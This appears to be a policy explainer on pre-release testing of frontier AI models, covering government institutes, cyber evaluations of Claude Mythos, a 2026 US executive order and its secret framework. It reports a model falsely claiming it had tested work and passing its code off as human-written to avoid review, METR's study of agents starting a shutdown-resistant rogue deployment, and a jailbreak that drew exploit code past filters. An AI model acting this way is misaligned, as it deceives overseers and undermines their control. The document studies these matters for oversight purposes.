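# Pre-release testing of frontier AI models: review periods, capability thresholds, secure handling and public reporting

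## What pre-release testing is and what a regime has to settle

In pre-release testing, government bodies or organisations independent of the developer examine a frontier AI model before it is released. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. Testers look mostly for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. They also look for signs that a model acts against the wishes of the people who run it. In the United States and Britain, the practice developed through voluntary agreements between developers and governments.

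### How governments came to test models

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release, but nothing enforced the promise. That November, around the time of an international summit on AI safety in Britain, the British and American governments created institutes that could do some of the testing. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had argued that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". His government turned an existing taskforce, which had started with £100 million, into the AI Safety Institute. The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and received $10 million the following March.

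In April 2024 the press reported that many developers had still not shared unreleased models for testing, and Nick Clegg of Meta said that companies were waiting for the two institutes to agree on common procedures. That month the institutes agreed to run at least one joint test. The American institute signed access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. The two institutes published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November and a second, of OpenAI's o1, in December.

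Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested the cyber abilities of successive models since 2023, so it can compare a new model with its predecessors. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main government contact for testing, and FedScoop, a trade publication on government technology, judged that its primary role had stayed more or less the same.

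CAISI changed its name again in October 2026, during President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign. According to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the agency makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models.

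Third-party evaluators, which belong to neither the developer nor the government, work alongside these two bodies. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2022 by the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, and has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic before release. These evaluators need the developer's consent to access its models, so they are not fully independent of it.

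Pre-release testing was a specialist subject until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to make it generally available. In Anthropic's own tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Opinions differed on how significant this was, but governments wanted independent verification, according to *That Mythos moment* by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

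The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The testers also ran the model through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimate would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

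Even that finding was soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, whereas the April version had failed every time. A test result applies only to the version tested. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the US voluntary framework, followed in June.

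### What the tests measure

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware, change it and pass it on. Most users of frontier models don't have a copy. They send requests to the developer's servers and receive the model's output. Some developers publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model.

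A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The result depends on how hard testers try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They can give the model better instructions, software tools, more computing time or further training. UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in each simulated attack, and its performance was still improving at that limit. A poor score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is harmless if testers made little effort at elicitation.

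Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model's capabilities, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. Testing a model's capabilities doesn't show how well its safeguards work, or vice versa, just as measuring how poisonous a pill is doesn't show whether a child can open the bottle.

The successor to Mythos Preview shows the difference clearly, because Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms on 9 June 2026. Selected partners got Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, while Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone with filters that block work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the models, includes a test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that divides the path from a first crash to full control into 16 steps. With safeguards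 off, Mythos 5 completed 10.4 steps on average and reached full control on more than half of the flaws. With safeguards on, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

The first of these results is a capability finding. The second is only the beginning of a safeguard test, since an ordinary benchmark run includes no attempts to get past the filters. Testing them properly requires someone to attack them. Anthropic had its own staff, UK AISI and outside bounty hunters do this, and judged that breaking the filters was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

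A regime needs to test both capabilities and safeguards because safeguards don't constrain everyone who might use a model. Part of Fable 5's protection, for example, is a separate AI model that reviews suspicious traffic, and a thief who copied the weights would have no reason to run it. The capability result is the relevant one for judging what the thief, or a partner with the safeguards lifted, could do.

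### From training to general release

A tester could in principle step in at several points in a model's life. Before training there is no model to test, but the developer's plans can still be checked. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that developers notify the government of a planned training run and eventually submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the operators of nuclear plants do. Such an argument has to rest on forecasts. Belfield observed that people often learn what a system can do only after its training, or even its deployment, so governments use the amount of computing power as a stand-in for capability.

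During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights. It can also use them to make a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards, so testers can measure its abilities without running into refusals. UK AISI tested the cyber abilities of Mythos 5 on early snapshots, and the biologists and chemists who probed it for help with weapons used an earlier helpful-only version. Starting early gives testers more time, but they aren't testing the final product. Anthropic expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities, but did not compare them directly. UK AISI saw a jump between two versions of Mythos Preview, which is a reason not to assume they are similar.

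The developer's own staff are usually the next to use the model, for real work on the company's systems. Internal use reveals behaviour that set exercises miss. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5 falsely reporting that it had tested a piece of work from end to end, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before internal use, the company's first such check. Anthropic arranged it for fear that the model might damage internal infrastructure. Staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

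The next group is trusted partners, selected organisations that get a model before the general public does. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received Mythos Preview, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. Giving a model to a small group first and to wider groups later is called staged release.

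General release is the last step. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally in April. In June it generally released Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, an older, weaker model answers it on most of Anthropic's interfaces. A tester who had seen only Fable 5 would have learned rather little about what the partners were getting.

### Why release is the usual checkpoint, and what it misses

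Release is a natural place for a test because the developer then starts to lose control of the model. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can still switch it off, but once it publishes the weights, others can download them and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed the model after that. Such an assessment can warn users and inform policy, but it comes too late to prevent people from obtaining the model.

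Release is also a practical point for testing because a finished product exists and the developer wants the government's permission, or at least its goodwill, which gives the government leverage. Belfield called this arrangement release gate regulation. Under it, a regulator who is not satisfied could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before the model is released.

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* makes the main argument against relying on pre-release testing. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because their dangers fall mainly on the customer. A powerful model, however, can do harm while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that. Someone may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, or the model itself may pursue aims that nobody gave it.

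The evidence since then mostly supports METR. Anthropic itself judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt at theft could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected biological abilities of Mythos 5, though the company did not believe that such states were prioritising this. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviour. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic acknowledged that this behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

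METR then tested the internal stage directly. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, on a schedule not tied to product launches. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. Each company could redact its own information or drop out silently, and METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and marginal, so the finding is unlikely to reflect a bias against the companies.

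Testing before release is still worthwhile. METR called it likely necessary but insufficient on its own, and said that, at a minimum, developers should also test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. That seems right, though a day's review cannot replace monitoring afterwards.

It is also unclear what counts as "release". In April 2026, more than 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, although the model was officially not generally available. A rule that applied only to general availability would not have covered the model that caused the alarm.

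### The questions a regime has to answer

Anyone who designs a regime, or has to judge one, faces a series of decisions, and the early ones limit the later ones:

1. Who does the testing: a government body, third-party evaluators or both? How do they keep their independence from developers whose cooperation they need?
2. Which models come in? Computing power is easy to count in advance. Measured ability is closer to the danger, but someone has to measure it first.
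3. How long does the review period last, and does it start with an early snapshot or with the final weights? May the developer go ahead if the testers run out of time?
4. What access do testers get, and how do they and the developer keep the weights from being stolen in the process?
5. How do testers fit serious elicitation, and tests of both capabilities and safeguards, into the time they have?
6. What follows from a bad result: advice, stronger safeguards, release to trusted partners only, or no release at all? Who decides?
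7. What does the public learn about the results, and how soon, if the details could help an attacker?

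## The US voluntary framework of 2026 and what happened under it

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to design a testing framework with the AI industry. They finished on time, but the White House declined to publish the framework. Outsiders can therefore judge the American system only by the order's few paragraphs on testing and by how the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI that summer.

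### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending government computers and infrastructure against attack. Section 3 covers testing and puts three bodies in charge: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, but it does not share the lead.

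Under section 3(a), these agencies build a classified benchmark of the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The definition covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had mediocre cyber capabilities. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them wide discretion over what to share.

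The same clause gives the "determination" to the NSA director, who first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read strictly, "determination" refers to setting the threshold, not to deciding whether a particular model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both, which is probably right, since no other official is assigned to judge individual models. The federation objects that one official then both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake.

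Section 3(b) describes the voluntary framework, through which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against untrustworthy insiders, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early. The order has no criteria for choosing these partners. The nearest thing to guidance is in section 2, where the president tells CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

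Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing. Section 5 also denies companies any right that they could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials broke its terms.

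### What the 30 days come before

The order places the 30-day review period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", but many reports got this wrong. Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the 30 days came before a model's public release, and a summary in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) gave the same impression. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a close reading of section 3, pointed out the mistake soon after the signing.

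The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which went to partners but never to the public. Under the order, the government's 30 days would have ended before the partners got access, whereas a period tied to public release would never have begun. The order is better on this point than the version reported in the press, because it gives the government access before the first outside users.

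Just Security noted that the order does not limit how long the partners keep their privileged access, and has no rule for when everyone else gets the model or whether the government's own access ends. The government and a developer could agree never to release a model broadly. So a company cannot plan a public launch just by adding 30 days to its schedule. The 30-day period, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft, has received far more attention than the open-ended stage that follows it.

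### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before officials finished the framework. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required it to block access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

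The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way to get past the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The government's case comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic answered that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every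 model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government were well placed to check this specific claim, and the government published no evidence against it. Based on what is public, the jailbreak itself gave attackers little they did not already have. The administration still had some grounds for worry, because Fable 5 had the same weights as Mythos 5 behind its filters, and on 12 June it may not have been clear how much further the technique would go. The two sides had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic later began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

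The US government had already been involved before the launch, which is the most awkward fact for the design of a testing regime. In the weeks before 9 June, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government still acted three days after release, on the basis of a single outside report.

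The legal basis was new as well. The Commerce Department did not publish it, but Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks it was most likely the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. They also let the department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without the usual public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

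Rozenshtein found the authority plausible for a model's weights but much less certain for use of the model over the internet, since a remote user never receives the weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it. Anthropic complied with the letter but disputed its reasons.

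The government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

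The settlement covered more than the filter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research.

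### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and that it was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" on social media and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

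It is less clear how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it just sent a list of names. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says, however, that the administration would approve customers case by case. The request reportedly followed concerns at two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. According to the article, the offices thought a slower release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments had the models.

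On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 came out the next day, after a restricted stage of 13 days. The order of access was close to the scheme in section 3, with the government first, then partners, then the public, although the framework did not yet exist. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July that it had also made its 3.5 Flash Cyber model available to the government before release.

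### A finished framework that stayed unpublished

Officials completed the framework on 1 August. On 4 August the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that only companies participating in the process would get the details. The White House declined to comment. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while the public and much of the industry still did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

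A few details have leaked. The White House plan to vet AI models would reportedly exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Roughly 100 organisations had approved early access, with no published criteria for joining them, according to De Mooy (2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Allied governments could not tell whether they qualified. When Axios asked the European Union and Britain, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

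Smaller developers objected in particular to being left out of discussions about the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source companies, though by Forlini's account some smaller companies attended the August meeting. A start-up that expects to build a covered model in a year would want to know what to expect under the framework, which its largest competitors already know.

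Attempts to get the text released have so far produced very little:

- **7 August:** Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the framework, the list of participants and the legal authority behind it, under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records would lose their value within weeks, because new models were already going through the process.
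- **1 September:** The group sued. Its summary of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), names the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the same two White House offices that had raised concerns about GPT-5.6.
- **9 September:** More than 25 organisations from left and right asked the president to publish the framework, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).
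- **Mid-September:** The government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, went through them and found nearly everything of substance blacked out. About all he learned was that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.
- **Early November:** The Office of the National Cyber Director refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement that the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

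### Is it licensing in all but name?

Critics on both left and right argue that the voluntary programme amounts to a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described it on 26 June as "de facto involuntary licensing". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives the longest version of the argument. It contends that three steps together created a licensing regime, though no single one did. The government punished one developer with export controls, a second developer gave up a planned launch when asked two weeks later, and the government then told the second developer when it could go ahead.

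The administration has not answered the charge in detail, so its position has to be inferred. The order explicitly disclaims licensing. Sacks presented the export controls as a last resort against one company that he said had put its product ahead of safety. The GPT-5.6 preview was reportedly meant to give defenders and intelligence agencies a head start. On this account, the government makes requests, which companies mostly accept, and reserves its compulsory powers for emergencies.

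Which side is right depends partly on what counts as a licence. A licence ordinarily means a permission that the law requires before someone may do something. The order requires no such permission, and a developer who released a covered model without telling anyone would not be violating the order. De Mooy, who criticises the process, accepts that an executive order cannot impose new duties of this kind unless a statute already provides the power.

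For 18 days, the Commerce Department required a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that "a license is no longer required" for either model. The department lifted the requirement after Anthropic promised to cooperate on protocols for future models, and reserved the power to restore it. This seems stronger evidence for the critics than anything that happened to OpenAI, because cooperation is hardly voluntary when a company has to agree to it to keep selling its current model.

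In the case of GPT-5.6, the Center for American Progress infers from the timing that OpenAI feared the same treatment as Anthropic, but there is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The inference is natural, and Altman's post makes it plain that OpenAI would have preferred another course. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If those reports were accurate, the problem was less a general licensing system than a power that the government used against one company and might or might not use against others. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export controls.

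Just Security gives another reason to doubt that companies took part only out of fear. The leading developers help write the framework and choose the partners, and if the result restricts advanced models to a small group, they will be in that group. Such companies may prefer an informal process that depends on access to officials over a statute. This could well be true of some developers while others feel coerced.

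"Licensing in all but name" is therefore a fair description of June and early July 2026. Both episodes came before officials had finished the framework, so they are evidence of how this government behaves, not of the framework's terms. Whether the description still fits depends on what happens to a developer that declines to take part, and no published text covers this.

The comparison with licensing may also be too kind, because someone who applies for an ordinary licence can find out the requirements, gets a decision and can usually appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew the requirements in this case, apparently including the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers had started to rely on the model.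 Several of the critics don't object to the government having the power to stop a release. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power, provided that it comes from a statute with a fair and transparent process, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the June action may have been legitimate. The Center is more worried about favouritism, because under secret rules an administration could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

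### Secret tests and secret rules

The dispute over secrecy is easier to settle if the tests and the rules are considered separately. There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. If they leaked, they could end up in a model's training data, and its score would no longer mean much. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to do badly on them. Some tests may contain real flaws or attack methods that a criminal could use. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, and the order requires a classified benchmarking process.

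None of those reasons applies to the rules of procedure, which cover when the 30 days start, what may happen when they end, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, and whom a developer can ask to reconsider a decision. A hostile state gains little from knowing these rules. Section 3 of the order classifies the benchmarking process but leaves open whether to publish the framework, so the administration made a separate choice to keep the rules secret. Nobody has given a public reason for it. The large developers have seen the document, but their smaller competitors, their customers and most of the public have not. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* (Rocco), Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that a rulebook restrains companies only if people outside them know the rules.

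Deciding whether to publish the threshold is hard because it belongs partly to the tests and partly to the rules. Developers need some idea of it to plan a release, but an exact figure would encourage companies to stop just short of it and might reveal something about the benchmark. De Mooy points to the precedent of export control, where for decades the government published the encryption key length or computer performance at which its rules applied but kept its assessment methods classified. The parallel is imperfect because anyone can read a key length off a product, while a model's hacking ability can only be found by testing. Officials could still publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, along with a rough screen developers could use to judge when to expect one.

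Governments routinely put the classified parts of a document in a separate annex. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration about its limits on access to AI models. Their letter, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The framework could take the same form, with the rules in the main text and the benchmark in the annex.

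## Choosing who does the testing

Governments can choose from four main types of tester: an intelligence agency such as the NSA, a civilian institute such as CAISI or UK AISI, a federally funded research centre (a laboratory that a university or nonprofit runs under long-term contract with a government department), or private evaluators such as METR, licensed or unlicensed. The June order gave the NSA the leading role. A bill in Congress would rely on licensed private evaluators. Two of the largest developers have recently let private evaluators work inside their companies.

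### What each kind of tester offers

| | Intelligence agency | Civilian institute | Research centre | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it knows best** | Methods of attack, including secret ones | How to test AI models, and how earlier models performed | Cybersecurity and defence technology | How models behave, sometimes from inside the developer |
| **Secrets it can hold** | Highly classified material | Company secrets, and classified material if its staff have clearance | Company secrets and classified material | Company secrets, under contract |
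| **Who pays it** | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | The sponsoring department | Donors, customers or the developer |
| **Who can dismiss it** | The president | The minister or secretary in charge | The sponsor, by ending the contract | The developer, or a licensing authority if there is one |

An intelligence agency is the obvious choice for testing cyber capabilities, because judging how much a model adds to secret attacks requires knowing about them. But the NSA also has a conflict of interest. Part of its work is breaking into foreign networks, and the unknown flaws a model finds help with that only until someone repairs them. No public evidence shows that this conflict has affected the NSA's part in the framework, but outsiders could hardly tell, because the benchmark is classified. The president can also replace the agency's director at any time, as President Trump did with General Timothy Haugh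 in April 2025.

A civilian institute can assess dangers beyond hacking and publish evaluations for other researchers to criticise, but politicians can quickly redirect it. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write a director's duties into law, including a process for voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate frontier systems. Such a law would make the American institute harder to close or redirect, but the institute would still evaluate only the models that developers chose to submit.

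The British institute started with more than ten times as much money as the American one. Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

It is harder to say how many models each tester could handle. Between April and early June, UK AISI had three large testing jobs from Anthropic alone. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models 17 days apart, so two 30-day reviews would have overlapped. A single tester probably could not fully review models from four or five developers at once.

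### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA director's double role. The danger is that if the NSA's benchmark leaves out some type of attack, a model that is very good at that type would score below the threshold, and the same office that built the benchmark would then declare the model not covered.

An outside check is more important here than usual because the NSA's threshold is classified and the order creates no way to appeal. Many regulators both write and apply standards, so the double role alone is not enough to condemn the arrangement, but those regulators usually publish their standards, and companies can appeal their decisions.

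The federation proposes that the Defense Department designate research centres as third-party assessors. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal follows FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check cloud services before federal agencies authorise their use. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

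These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, which is why the federation considers the extra time and cost manageable.

The proposal does less to make the assessors independent of the NSA. The federation counts the centres' existing work for the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but it is also a reason for caution. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A centre that needs the department to renew its contract may hesitate to report that the department's benchmark is wrong. Anthropic, which has been fighting the department in court, would also be unlikely to see a defense contractor as neutral. A civilian department could sponsor the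 assessors instead, which would keep most of the benefits and remove much of this problem.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators

At present, American developers mostly choose their own private evaluators and can stop working with them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would add a licensing authority. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House science committee. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still listed it as pending in Energy and Commerce.

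The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organizations". Each of the largest developers would have to retain one. To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrections, how it would keep its methods up to date, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

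The bill would require verification organisations to report where their money comes from and to audit their own staff and leaders. With each assessment, a senior officer would certify that the organisation has no conflicts of interest. But the bill leaves the definition of a conflict to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write.

The bill sets more explicit independence rules for a less important role, the auditor that large developers would have to hire every year to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The section on verification organisations has neither rule. The regulations could add both, but it would be safer for Congress to put them in the statute.

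A developer could also shop around. It would choose its verification organisation, and presumably pay it, and nothing in the bill stops it from replacing a strict one with a more lenient one. The main counterweight is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The organisation's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
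- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A material change compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified did not have adequate protection against catastrophic risk.
- Advances in technology made its methods obsolete.
- It failed to meet its other obligations under the act.

An organisation could keep its licence after a verified model proved inadequate if it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a strong reason to document problems, but it may also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports less useful.

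Losing its licence would be almost the only serious penalty for an evaluator. The fines in this part of the bill, up to $1 million per violation per day, fall on developers. People could sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some such protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the bill also protects evaluators who miss a danger through carelessness.

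People who want more outside auditing have generally welcomed the bill. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but wanted changes to the text.

There may not be enough evaluators. A developer would have up to a year to retain one after the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with room for the work. Together with the 180 days allowed for writing regulations, this means the system could take a year and a half or more to start. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many organisations hold licences and whether they can meet demand. But demand would be limited, because only developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would need an evaluator.

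The FRONTIER Act would give states less room to build their own testing systems. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk. The summary names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, argues that the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. If the Act passed, California could still do so by paying for research and training, but not by placing new testing duties on developers.

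### Periodic assessment instead of a test before release

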